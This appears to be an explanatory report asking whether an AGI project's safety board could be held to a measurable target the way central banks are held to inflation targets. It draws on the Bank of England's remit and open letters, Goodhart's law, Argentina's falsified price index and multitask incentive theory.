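# Can an AGI project's safety mandate be made as measurable as an inflation target?

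## What does an inflation target let legislators do?

An inflation target is a published rate of consumer price growth, often 2% a year, that a central bank is responsible for achieving. A central bank is the public institution that issues a country's money and steers its short-term interest rates. Raising rates makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and prices tend to rise more slowly. Cutting rates usually increases spending and employment for a while, and prices too. These decisions affect everyone with a mortgage, a job or savings. In most rich democracies an insulated board makes them, meaning one whose members elected politicians cannot overrule or dismiss at will. Almost all advanced economies had adopted some form of central bank independence by 2020, according to the Bank of England's evidence to MPs, reported in ABC Money's *Bank of England tells MPs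 independence should stay but machinery can improve* (2026).

Legislators tolerate an unelected board setting interest rates partly because they can check its work against a public number. Some writers on artificial intelligence want a board with comparable authority over an AGI project, meaning a company, consortium or state programme that is trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive work. Whether an AGI board could have such a number depends first on what the number does for legislators.

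### Why politicians give the interest rate away

The standard argument for insulation is time inconsistency, which the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out in 1977. The best policy to announce can stop being the best one to carry out once people have acted on the announcement.

Suppose a government promises 2% inflation, and unions and employers believe it and agree pay rises of 2% for the year. With wages fixed and an election coming, the government cuts interest rates. Firms can now raise prices without paying their workers more, so they hire. Unemployment falls in time for the vote, and inflation reaches 5%. At the next pay round nobody believes the 2% promise, so everyone settles for 5%. The loose policy no longer surprises anyone, so unemployment returns to its earlier level while inflation stays at 5%. The government may have meant its promise when it made it, but its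 incentives changed once wages were set.

Robert Barro and David Gordon gave the argument a simple algebraic form in 1983. Let *x* be the number of points by which inflation overshoots its target and *e* the overshoot that wage-setters expect. The government's cost is *x*²/2 − *b*(*x* − *e*), where *b* is the value it puts on each point of surprise inflation. Once *e* is fixed, the cost is lowest at *x* = *b*, whatever *e* happens to be. If *b* is 3, the government will always overshoot by 3 points. Wage-setters can work this out too, so *e* is also 3, the surprise is zero and the cost is 4.5. A government that could tie its own hands at *x* = 0 would have a cost of zero. (It might not need a board to do so: Barro and Gordon also showed that a government which cares enough about its future reputation can partly discipline itself.)

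Legislators can bind themselves by giving the decision to people who face no election. According to ABC Money's summary of the Bank of England's evidence, independence lets a central bank make difficult decisions in the long-term public interest, away from political pressure to put the short term ahead of stable prices.

The argument gives politicians a reason to give up control of the interest rate, but not the choice of what the interest rate is for. Economists distinguish goal independence, where the board decides what to aim at, from instrument independence, where it decides only how to get there. The terms come from a 1994 paper by Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer. The Bank of England has only instrument independence, since ministers choose the 2% inflation target. The US Federal Reserve has more room, because Congress wrote maximum employment and stable prices into law without attaching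 figures, and the Fed picked its own 2% target in 2012. The economist Robert Hetzel has complained that the Fed's relationship with Congress is opaque and its decisions too discretionary. He argues, in a policy brief featured in The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?*, that a rule-based framework with clearly communicated objectives would let Congress and the public assess what the Fed does.

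### One turn of the British cycle

The UK has about the most explicit version of the arrangement. It starts with the remit, the written instruction in which a legislature or minister tells a board what to achieve. The Bank of England Act 1998 requires the Treasury (the finance ministry) to define price stability at least once every twelve months. On 28 October 2026 the Chancellor of the Exchequer (the finance minister), John Healey, did so in a letter to the Bank's Governor, Andrew Bailey, which he copied to the chairs of two parliamentary committees. According to ABC Money's *Healey keeps Bank of England’s 2% inflation target* (2026), he reconfirmed a target of a 2% rise in the Consumer Prices Index (CPI) over 12 months. The target applies at all times and is symmetric, so inflation below it counts as a miss just as inflation above it does. A yearly remit is unusual; the Bank told MPs that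 other countries review theirs perhaps every five years.

The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) then decides how to respond. It has nine members: the Governor, three deputy governors, the Bank's chief economist and four outsiders appointed by the Chancellor. The MPC meets eight times a year, each member has one vote, and the Bank publishes the minutes and votes at the same time as the decision. On 5 November 2026 it voted eight to one to raise the interest rate to 4%. The government cannot reverse that vote, although the Act gives the Treasury a reserve power to direct the Bank in extreme economic circumstances.

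The Office for National Statistics, a public body separate from the Bank, publishes the inflation rate each month. On 18 November it put October's inflation at 3.6%, up from 3.5% a month earlier but below the Bank's forecast of 3.7%, according to Daily Sabah's *UK inflation hits 1-year high but markets trim rate hike bets* (2026). An MP can compare that rate with the 2% target without knowing economics or relying on the Bank.

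If inflation strays more than one percentage point from the target in either direction, above 3% or below 1%, the Governor has to write an open letter to the Chancellor. HM Treasury's *HMT open letters* lists what must go in it:

- why inflation has moved away from the target, and the outlook for it
- what the committee is doing in response
- how long it thinks the return to target should take
- what trade-off it has made between inflation and the stability of output
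- how all this meets the government's objectives

The Governor publishes the letter alongside the minutes of the next MPC meeting, so that the committee has time to agree on a strategy before explaining it. If inflation is still out of range after three months, the Governor must write again.

A case from the spring of 2026 shows how much information this extracts. On 22 April the statistics office reported inflation of 3.3% for March. In his letter of 30 April, Bailey (2026) largely blamed the conflict in the Middle East, which had restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and pushed the average petrol price from 130 to around 157 pence a litre. He also gave figures that a sceptic could use to test that account. Energy had directly contributed 0.3 percentage points to a rate that was 1.3 points over target, while services prices were rising at 4.5%, which he described as too high to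 be consistent with the target. He expected inflation to average 3.3% in the third quarter and somewhat more in the fourth, and he reported that the committee had voted to hold the interest rate at 3.75%. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, replied the same day. So when the October figure came in at 3.6%, two weeks after the committee had raised rates, anyone could compare it with the Governor's April forecast and ask whether the committee should have raised rates sooner.

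The Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, receives copies of the letters, questions MPC members, and can examine the regime as a whole as well as individual decisions. In September 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the Bank's independence still works. The committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026) begins with inflation, which has averaged 2.5% since independence in 1997, compared with 7.3% over the thirty years before, but has been above target for most of the last five years.

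Some critics think the Bank of England is not held to account firmly enough. In *A plea to enhance the Bank of England's accountability*, the economist Juan Castañeda and the philosopher Paola Romero ask readers whether they could name any member of the Monetary Policy Committee other than the Governor, let alone vote one out. Inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, a year after the Bank's central forecast had it peaking at 4–5%, and they want to know who is responsible. They have a point, because the inflation figure alone doesn't show how much was due to bad luck, such as an oil shock, and how much to bad judgement.

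But their complaint also relies on the number. They can say when the Bank missed its target, by how much, and against which forecast, and nobody at the Bank can dispute any of it. The target determines when the board owes an explanation and what it must explain, so the board can't choose either. It doesn't determine how well the board did its job.

### What happens to a board that misses

New Zealand, the first country to adopt a formal inflation target, made the Governor of its central bank, rather than a committee, answerable for meeting it. Under the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989, the finance minister and the Governor signed a public agreement on the target, at first a range of 0–2%. The agreement was in effect a performance contract, since the minister could have the Governor removed if his performance against the target was inadequate.

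No governor was ever dismissed under the clause. Inflation went above the range in the mid-1990s, and the Governor, Don Brash, kept his post until he left for politics in 2002. The agreements allowed for shocks outside the bank's control, so a minister who wanted to dismiss a governor over a miss would have had to win a public argument about its cause. New Zealand has since moved closer to the British pattern. A committee has set interest rates since 2019. Under the Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021, which took effect in July 2022, the minister issues a remit, now 1–3% with a focus on the 2% midpoint. The Act allows removal for "just cause", which depends on things like misconduct and neglect of duty, not on the inflation rate.

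Similarly, British law lets the Bank of England remove a member of its Monetary Policy Committee, with the Chancellor's consent, only on narrow grounds such as long absence, bankruptcy or unfitness for the work. Neither missing the target nor setting a rate the government dislikes is grounds for removal. Ministers have more influence through appointments, because the four outside members serve renewable three-year terms.

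In the United States the protection was in doubt until recently. Governors of the Federal Reserve serve fourteen-year terms "unless sooner removed for cause by the President", and in August 2025 President Trump tried to remove one of them, Lisa Cook, over allegations that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against him 5–4 in *Trump v. Cook*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), the majority held that the protection is constitutional, that courts can review a President's claim to have cause, and that a governor must have notice and a chance to rebut the charges before removal. The Court did not decide whether Trump had cause to remove Cook. It left the facts to the lower courts and let her stay in office in the meantime.

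On the same day, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down similar protection for members of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection. According to the Congressional Research Service, the two rulings together make the Fed the only exception, for now, to a general rule that the President must be able to dismiss senior executive officials at will. The majority justified the exception on the grounds that the Fed descends from the national banks of the founding era, a history that no new agency would have.

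### The AGI project and its board

Private companies do most of the work towards AGI today, but governments might take it over, and some people want them to. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, sets out what such a programme would need to be safe, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea.

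Her design centres on a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding powers under an act of Congress. The board would approve or refuse the training of any large model that uses more computing power than the project has used before, and the use of a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. For example, if the engineers wanted a newly trained model to help build its successor, they would first have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. The board would then vote, and a consequential or irreversible step would need a supermajority. If the engineers could not make the case, the project would stop there.

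The reasons for insulating such a board resemble those for insulating a central bank. A promise to pause when a model looks dangerous becomes hard to keep once a rival is close behind. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Anthropic, a leading AI company, had written a clause into its safety policy allowing it to lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was outpacing it. She also expects that organisational incentives inside any project will favour people with more relaxed views of the risk.

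The parallel is limited, though. A government gains nothing by breaking its inflation promise, because wage-setters expect it to. An AGI project that breaks a promise to pause may well get the faster progress it wanted, while everyone else carries the risk. Outside scrutiny of the board is therefore more important than it is for a central bank, since the project will not learn to keep its promises from its own disappointment.

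The American version of the board might also be less insulated than its designers hoped. Hastings-Woodhouse, writing before *Slaughter*, models appointments on two nuclear safety agencies. After that ruling, a President could probably dismiss the members of a new executive agency at will, unless the courts found another exception.

Proposals and company charters tend to give an AGI project's board two mandates, one for safety and one for benefit. Under the safety mandate, the board must prevent severe harm from the project's systems. In Hastings-Woodhouse's account, these harms are misuse (such as help with biological weapons), loss of human control over the systems, and military escalation between states. Under the benefit mandate, the board must make the project's results serve the public. This mandate comes from the worry that a technology able to do most cognitive work could enrich or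 empower whoever owns it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, combined the two in its 2018 charter, which commits it to building "safe and beneficial" AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit her board to technical safety and leave decisions about strategic use to the wider government, partly to avoid concentrating power in one small body, but she concedes that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategic use.

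A legislature could easily write either mandate into law, just as it could have told the Bank of England to "keep prices reasonable". Legislators do sometimes delegate on terms that loose, with financial stability the main example. The lack of a numerical target would matter at the first annual hearing. MPs questioning Andrew Bailey can start from the gap between the statistics office's inflation figure of 3.6% and the Chancellor's target of 2%. If the chair of an AGI board told them that the project was safe and its benefits were on the way, it is unclear what they could check those claims against.

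## Why is the inflation number hard to game, and when has it failed?

MPs can confront Andrew Bailey with the gap between 3.6% inflation and the 2% target because the Bank of England produces neither number. That independence is one of six properties that make the inflation rate useful to a legislature, and each can serve as a test for any other number proposed for a board. The number should be publicly observable, frequently updated, independently measured, responsive to the board's actions, and faithful to the purpose, with a target set at an agreed level. This report drew the list from the inflation case, and another writer might well divide it differently.

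### The six tests

A publicly observable number is one that anybody can look up and, ideally, recompute. The Office for National Statistics' *Consumer price inflation, UK* (2026) gives both the inflation rate and the index behind it. The CPI was 139.8 in October 2025 (2015 = 100) and 144.9 a year later. Dividing the later figure by the earlier one gives a rise of 3.6%. Anyone who buys petrol or bread also has some idea of whether prices are going up.

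The statistics office also publishes the number every month, on a date announced in advance, and the MPC usually has a new figure or two before each meeting. An outside member who serves a three-year term will see about 36 monthly figures, so MPs can find out how inflation is turning out while the member is still in office.

The people who compile the inflation number are not the people it is used to judge. The statistics office is separate from the Bank, and a regulator reviews its inflation figures against a code of practice (News Anyway, *UK CPI inflation rises to 3.6% in October as RPI reaches 4.2%*, 2026). The office can still make mistakes. In June 2025 it admitted that an error in its vehicle tax data had led it to overstate April's inflation rate by 0.1 percentage points. The Chancellor's letter to the Governor that month pointed out that the correct figure would still have triggered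 an open letter (HM Treasury, 2025). The admission was embarrassing for the statisticians, but they had no interest rate decision to defend.

A number is responsive if the board can move it. The MPC can move inflation, though slowly. Alan Taylor, an outside member of the committee, said in a 2026 speech published by the Bank of England that a decision takes some 12 to 18 months to have its full effect. The effect can also be hard to see in the data when the board is doing its job well. In 2003 Milton Friedman compared the Federal Reserve to a thermostat. A good thermostat keeps a house at 20 degrees whatever the weather, so a plot of the boiler's output against the indoor temperature would show no relationship. Economists therefore have to look for interest rate changes that had little to do with the state of the economy, and see what prices did afterwards.

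A measure is faithful if hitting the number achieves what the public wanted. The CPI does well here, though not perfectly. It leaves out the housing costs of people who own their homes (a version that includes them rose by 3.7% in the year to October) and the prices of houses and shares. Edward Chancellor, a financial historian, criticised the second omission in evidence to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023). He argued that globalisation, which the Bank couldn't control, had held inflation down, and that the Bank had responded by cutting interest rates to a record low, which fed bubbles in housing and other assets. If he is right, a board can meet its target on a faithful measure of consumer prices and still do damage that the measure leaves out. Any board with several tasks and a number for only one of them runs this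 risk.

Finally, people have to agree on the level, because nothing in economics singles out 2%. Charles Goodhart, an economist who helped design New Zealand's target, told the Lords committee that he and his colleagues chose 2% partly because people would hardly notice price rises that small. They also wanted interest rates far enough above zero that the central bank could cut them in a recession. With hindsight he would have chosen 1%, or even 0.5%. Kevin Warsh, a former member of the Federal Reserve's board when he gave evidence, preferred a range because inflation isn't measured precisely enough to justify a single figure.

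For accountability, choosing the best target matters less than having ministers set it before anyone knows the result. When Gordon Brown, as Chancellor, switched the British target to the CPI in 2003, he cut it from 2.5% to 2% because the CPI tends to come out about half a point below the index it replaced. Leaving it at 2.5% would have loosened the target without any announcement. In 2023, when a higher target would have made the Bank's record look better, the Lords committee's witnesses firmly opposed raising it.

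The board has few ways to cheat. It doesn't collect the prices, choose the index or set the target level, so it can change the figure only by changing what people pay.

### Goodhart's law and the money supply

Britain adopted this target after failing to control inflation by targeting the money supply, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits that people and firms hold. In the 1970s many economists thought that controlling the money supply was the way to control inflation. Their argument starts from an accounting identity, *MV* = *PY*, where *M* is the amount of money, *V* is the number of times the average pound is spent in a year, *P* is the price level and *Y* is the quantity of goods and services sold. It follows that inflation is approximately money growth plus growth in *V* minus growth in output. So if *V* is steady and output grows by 2% a year, a government that holds money growth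 to 7% should get inflation of 5%. The plan works only if *V* is predictable.

Goodhart, who then worked at the Bank of England, had studied that question. In 1970 the Bank asked him to assess how predictable the demand for money was, and he found it fairly predictable. A year later the authorities freed British banks to compete harder for deposits, and within a couple of years the pattern had broken down. In a 1975 paper for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia, Goodhart remarked that a pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" when the authorities start using it to steer the economy. The remark was an aside, but it became known as Goodhart's law. The more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is a paraphrase that the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997.

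British governments nevertheless began publishing money targets in 1976, and in 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government put them at the centre of its economic policy. It wanted sterling M3, a measure of cash and most sterling bank deposits, to grow by 7–11% in the first year. Sterling M3 grew by nearly 20%. Meanwhile inflation fell from almost 22% in May 1980 to under 4% three years later, and unemployment passed three million. The overshoot suggested that policy was much too loose, even though the country was in a recession that high interest rates had helped to cause.

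Banks caused some of the confusion. During the 1970s the Bank of England had run a scheme, nicknamed the corset, that penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks got around it by arranging credit for their customers in forms that didn't count as deposits, so the money figures showed restraint while borrowing continued. When the Bank abolished the corset in June 1980, much of this business returned to the banks' books and sterling M3 rose sharply. Savers also contributed. The government was relying on high interest rates to slow the growth of money, but high rates also made interest-bearing accounts more attractive, and those accounts were part of sterling M3. People held more money and spent it more slowly, so *V* fell and the link between money and prices broke down.

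Nigel Lawson, the Chancellor, suspended the sterling M3 target in 1985, and the government soon dropped it. The government then targeted the exchange rate. In 1990 the pound joined the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied it to other European currencies, but it was forced out in September 1992. A month later the government adopted an inflation target, at first a range of 1–4%.

The money supply and the exchange rate are intermediate targets, set on something thought to drive the outcome. Inflation is a final target, because it is the outcome the public cares about. A government with an intermediate target relies on a relationship that consists of the behaviour of bankers and savers, who will change what they do when the government's rules make it worth their while. An inflation target doesn't rely on such a relationship. If the connection between interest rates and prices shifts,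 the Bank has the harder job of working out the new one, but 2% inflation still means the same thing to the public and to MPs.

Intermediate targets do have the advantage of responding to policy sooner. Money figures react within months, whereas a board with an inflation target has to wait a year or more to see whether it got a decision right. Until then, both the board and outsiders judging the decision have to rely on forecasts.

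### Interference by governments

Unlike a board, a government can manipulate the index. It can legally lower measured inflation by cutting a sales tax or subsidising something in the basket. A British government scheme called Great British Summer Savings ended on 1 September 2026. According to News Anyway, the statistics office said this had probably pushed up the prices of cinema tickets and cultural events, though with little effect on the overall rate. A government can also put pressure on the statisticians if it employs them.

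Argentina is the best-known case. In January 2007 the government removed Graciela Bevacqua, the official in charge of the consumer price index at the national statistics institute, after she resisted political pressure over how her staff compiled it. For years afterwards official inflation stayed at around 10% or lower, while private economists estimated 20% or more. The government had a financial motive as well as a political one, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index, so reporting lower inflation saved it money.

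Hardly anyone believed the official figures. Alberto Cavallo, an economist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built his own index from the prices that supermarkets posted online. He found inflation of about 20% a year between 2007 and 2011, against an official rate of about 8%. In 2011 the government began fining consultancies that published their own estimates, so opposition members of Congress, who had parliamentary immunity, published an average of the estimates instead. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) censured Argentina for inaccurate data, the first such censure of a member country. The government introduced a new index in 2014, but the IMF didn't lift the censure until November 2016, after a new government had overhauled the statistics institute.

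The fraud was easy to detect because prices are public. It still went on for years, since neither the private estimates nor the censure could force the government to stop. During those years, a legislature trying to judge a board by inflation would have had an official index that few people believed and several unofficial estimates that the government disputed.

Nobody has shown that the US figures are false, but on 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the agency that produces them. Erika McEntarfer was commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles both the employment figures and the consumer price index. Trump was reacting to the July 2025 employment report, not to inflation figures. The report had shown weak job growth and large downward revisions to the two previous months. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval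 as BLS commissioner*, reported that Trump accused McEntarfer of manipulating the report and offered no evidence.

He first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. An acting commissioner ran the bureau for a year, until the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. Matsumoto, an inflation specialist, had worked there since 2015. Mutikani found no sign that the figures had been manipulated in the meantime. The bureau had reported job losses in some months and a jump in inflation after the war with Iran began. A few hours before Matsumoto's confirmation, it published the largest downward revisions to job growth since those that led to McEntarfer's firing.

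The bureau has lost capacity, though. At the start of 2026, more than a third of its senior posts were vacant. A lack of resources has led it to collect fewer prices for the consumer price index, and it could not publish monthly inflation rates for October and November 2025 because of a 43-day government shutdown. The decline began long before the dismissal. Mint's *US jobs report* (2026), an opinion column, says the bureau's funding has fallen by well over 20% since 2010, after inflation. It calculates that about half of the monthly job changes reported in 2026 were too small to distinguish from zero.

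The Federal Reserve's target uses a different index, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) index. The Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes it but takes much of its price data from the BLS, so a weaker BLS makes the Fed's number less reliable too. American law also gives the official whose staff collect the prices less protection than the officials whose work the inflation rate is supposed to check, which is the wrong way round if the aim is a trustworthy number. After *Trump v. Cook*, a President needs a cause that will stand up in court to remove a Fed governor, but can end the BLS commissioner's four-year term early without giving a reason.

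### The overshoot of 2021–23

The inflation surge of 2021–22 tested the target itself more than any other episode, and it had nothing to do with falsified figures. British inflation jumped from 2.0% in July 2021 to 3.2% in August, which triggered an open letter. HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2021) noted the MPC's forecast that inflation would stay above target temporarily and then return to around 2%. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, the highest for 41 years. Inflation in the United States and the euro area peaked that year at around 9% and 10.6%.

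Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, wrote eleven open letters to three Chancellors between September 2021 and March 2024, roughly one every three months. The March 2023 exchange was the seventh in a row, according to HM Treasury's *CPI Inflation* (2023), and four more followed, the last when inflation was down to 3.4%. Nobody on the MPC lost their job, and Bailey is still Governor.

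Australia came closest to a dismissal. In July 2023 its government declined to extend the term of Philip Lowe, the governor of the Reserve Bank of Australia, though both his predecessors had received extensions. Lowe had suggested during the pandemic that interest rates would probably not rise until 2024, and many people had taken out mortgages relying on that. Even so, the government let his term run out rather than removing him for missing the target.

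Central banks mostly blamed supply shocks, which are events outside their control that make goods scarcer or more expensive. The pandemic had disrupted supply chains, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 sharply raised gas and food prices. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee, whose members included the former Governor Mervyn King, accepted this as part of the explanation, but concluded that inflation had stayed high for so long partly because of the Bank's mistakes, including relying too much on inadequate forecasting models. Some of its witnesses thought that the Bank had paid too little attention to the rapid growth of the money supply in 2020 and 2021. Money supply growth had failed as a target, but it might still have been useful as a warning, perhaps because nobody had been trying to hit a target for it.

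The public judged the Bank more harshly. Before the pandemic, the share of people satisfied with how the Bank set interest rates exceeded the share dissatisfied by about 30 percentage points. By August 2023 the dissatisfied were ahead by 21 points, the worst result since the survey began.

The Bank denied that it had been too slow, as Bloomberg's *UK Lawmakers Urge 5-Yearly BOE Review After Inflation ‘Errors’* reported. The most detailed defence is a thought experiment in Taylor's speech, which updates earlier work by two former MPC members, Ben Broadbent and Silvana Tenreyro. In it, a policymaker knows in 2020 everything that will happen to the British economy up to 2026, including the invasion, and cares only about inflation. This policymaker raises the interest rate above 10% in 2023, about twice its actual peak of 5.25%, and causes a recession as deep as the one after the 2008 financial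 crisis, and longer. Inflation still peaks above 7% and returns to target not much sooner than it actually did.

On this model, an MPC with perfect foresight would still have missed its target by more than five points, compared with the actual miss of nine. So the MPC could have prevented at most about four points of the overshoot, and only by putting millions of people out of work. The result depends on the Bank's estimates of how strongly interest rates affect prices, so a critic who distrusts its models won't find it conclusive. Taylor wasn't on the MPC in 2021, so he wasn't defending his own votes, but he has generally wanted lower interest rates than his colleagues. Still, the critics would need to show that a different and tolerable policy would have done much better, and the Lords committee didn't try to estimate how much of the overshoot was the Bank's fault.

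### Why a miss is weak evidence

It is generally hard to tell how much of a missed inflation target is the board's fault, because the inflation rate combines the effects of its decisions with those of outside shocks. Suppose, for illustration, that the board's mistakes typically move inflation by 1 percentage point in a year and outside shocks by 2. (These figures are standard deviations, and the mistakes and shocks are independent and follow a bell curve around zero.) The best estimate of the board's share of any miss is then 1² / (1² + 2²), or one fifth, so an overshoot of 3 points would suggest a mistake of only 0.6 points.

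Frequent readings help because shocks in different years can cancel out, while a board's persistent error does not. If inflation averaged 3 points over target for five years, and the shocks in each year were unrelated, the variance of the average shock would be 0.8, compared with 4 for a single year. The board's expected share of the miss would rise to 1 / 1.8, or 56%, which suggests a persistent error of about 1.7 points. British inflation has been above target for almost all of the past five years, so the MPC looks bad by this calculation. But the pandemic, the invasion of Ukraine and the war with Iran all pushed prices in the same direction, and each affected prices for a long time, so these five years of misses provide much less evidence than five years of unrelated shocks would.

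Lags make it even harder to judge decisions by the inflation rate. If a decision takes 12 to 18 months to have its full effect, October 2026's inflation rate mostly reflects decisions the MPC took between April and October 2025, before the Iran war pushed up the price of oil. Judging the MPC's November 2026 vote to raise rates will mean waiting until late 2027 or 2028, when other events may also have affected inflation.

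Hitting the target is also weak evidence that the central bank's policy worked. Inflation was low and stable in Britain for most of the two decades after 1997, but it was also low in most other rich countries, and several of the Lords committee's witnesses gave much of the credit to cheap goods from globalisation. Martin Wolf, the chief economics commentator at the *Financial Times*, told the committee that it was difficult to say how much of the success was due to the Bank's independence, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

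The Bank of England and the Fed are both missing their 2% targets. British inflation was 3.6% in October 2026, and American inflation on the PCE index was 3.8%, according to Marketplace's *Rising inflation strengthens case for Fed rate hikes* (2026). One rough way to separate shocks from policy is to look at core inflation, which leaves out energy and food (and, in Britain, alcohol and tobacco). British core inflation was 2.8%, which removes half of the overshoot. American core inflation was 3.3%, a three-year high, which leaves more than two-thirds of the overshoot in place. This suggests that the Fed has more to explain than the Bank of England. But expensive energy eventually raises the cost of almost everything else, so the war probably accounts for some of the overshoot in core inflation too. Daily Sabah reports that the Bank expects British inflation of nearly 5% in the second quarter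 of 2027, mainly because of energy prices.

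## What happens when only part of a mandate can be measured?

An AGI board would risk doing well on its one measurable job and badly on the others, a risk Edward Chancellor saw at the Bank of England. The board could publish test results, for example on whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon. But nobody could publish a comparable figure for how well the board had searched for dangers that no test covers yet.

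### Two tasks and one measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill pupils in whatever the tests covered, at the expense of curiosity and creative thinking. Standard models of incentive pay could not represent the opponents' worry, because the worker in them had only one task and a reward could only change how hard he worked. When a worker has two tasks, a reward also changes how he divides his time between them.

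Suppose an AGI board and its staff have 10 units of effort to spend. A unit spent on published tests is worth 1 to the public, and a unit spent searching for unknown hazards is worth 3. An even split yields 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20. Spending everything on the search would yield 30, but legislators would have no test results. Suppose also that legislators and journalists judge the board by its test results, and that members who want to keep their posts move all the effort to tests. The public then gets 10, half as much as under the even split. With all its effort still on tests, the board would need 20 units to make up the loss. Its published results would look better, though, because the effort behind them had doubled from 5 units to 10.

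The tests in this example stay accurate, and the damage happens in the parts of the mandate they don't measure. Goodhart's law describes a different problem, in which a measure stops tracking its purpose. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that it can be best to offer no reward for a useful task even when outsiders can measure it perfectly.

The example assumes that the two tasks compete for the same effort. Let *d* be the amount of searching the board gives up for each extra unit of testing. The public gains 1 from the extra testing and loses 3*d* from the reduced searching, so rewarding tests does good only if *d* is less than one third. In the example *d* is 1, so the public loses 2 for every unit of effort that moves to testing. The numerator of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best reward is the same net gain, *B*₁ − *B*₂(*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂), where *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values of a little more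 of the measured task and of the unmeasured one. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which comes from the worker's costs of effort, is *d*. The denominator grows with the noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk, so the reward should be weaker still when the test is noisy.

If the tasks help each other, *d* is negative and the conclusion reverses. Engineers who build a test of a model's hacking skills may come across a behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. If each unit of testing prompted half a unit of extra searching, that unit of testing would be worth 2.5 to the public, and legislators should reward tests more than the tests alone would justify. For an AGI board, the sign of *d* probably depends on how much testing it already does. The first tests of an unfamiliar model are likely to teach the staff a lot. Running a familiar test for the fiftieth time to improve a published score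 teaches them much less, and uses engineers and computing power that the search also needs. *d* is hard to estimate because nobody can measure the search.

Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and a job done without any care is worthless. The builder minds how much effort he makes in total, but not how he divides it between speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time then leads him to put all his effort into speed, so the owner should pay a flat fee. This assumes that the builder will willingly do some work without a bonus and divide it as the owner asks. That seems a fair assumption about people who would accept a post on an AI safety board, but it makes choosing them well more important than rewarding them well.

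The evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from business. Studies of American electronics firms found that the difficulty of measuring individual sales best predicted whether a firm employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives. That fits the theory's prediction about when firms avoid strong incentives, but it doesn't show how much damage a badly chosen incentive does, and a salesperson's work is very different from a public board's.

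They also suggest splitting the work. Their model favours giving the easily measured tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A legislature could have one body run the published tests to a strict standard and another, with no target, look for unknown hazards. Testing could not then take time away from the search. Both bodies would still need money and access to the models, and legislators who saw results from only one might prefer to fund that one.

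### Reputation in place of pay

Members of an insulated board usually receive a fixed salary, but they still have a reason to favour the measured task, because they care what other people think of their work and other people can only judge what they see. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, applies a model by Bengt Holmström in which an official works hard now so that people who might later promote or hire him will think he is capable. The model implies that this incentive works only if those people can see his performance, they can learn something from it about his ability in future tasks, he cares about the future, and the effort of impressing them is not too much of a burden.

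An AGI board would struggle with the first two. Outsiders would see no disaster whether the board had prevented one or had just been careless and lucky. The rest depends on whom legislators appoint. Someone in mid-career may be too eager to impress an AI company, while someone near retirement may not care much about future employers.

Tirole also explains how an official can come to neglect a task that everyone agrees is important. A poor result is evidence of low ability only if the official was trying. If nobody expects him to try, he loses nothing by doing badly, so he doesn't try, and the expectation proves correct. In Tirole's example, universities select on mathematics grades, so pupils neglect Latin, and Latin grades become a poor measure of ability. In one version of the model, an official can put all his effort into either of two tasks, and each choice is stable once people expect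 it. He can also split his effort evenly, but a slight personal preference for one task is enough to upset that balance.

Public bodies seem to behave this way. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson, whose book *Bureaucracy* (1989) describes diplomats with little interest in embassy security and admirals from aircraft carriers who won't press for more minesweepers. An AGI project staffed by people who made their names building powerful models might likewise have little interest in searching for hazards.

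In *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999) find that having several missions weakens officials' incentives. They find that incentives weaken further when the mission is "fuzzy", meaning that outsiders don't know which task the official has chosen.

Suppose a capable board gets a good result 80% of the time on the task it concentrates on, and a weak board 20% of the time. On a task they neglect, both get a good result 20% of the time. An MP starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the board is capable. If she knows it is concentrating on tests, a good test result raises that to 80% and a bad one lowers it to 20%. If she thinks it is equally likely to be concentrating on something else, a good result raises it only to 71% and a bad one lowers it only to 38%. The gap between the two outcomes has fallen from 60 points to 33, so a test result makes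 less difference to the board's reputation, and the board has less reason to work for a good one.

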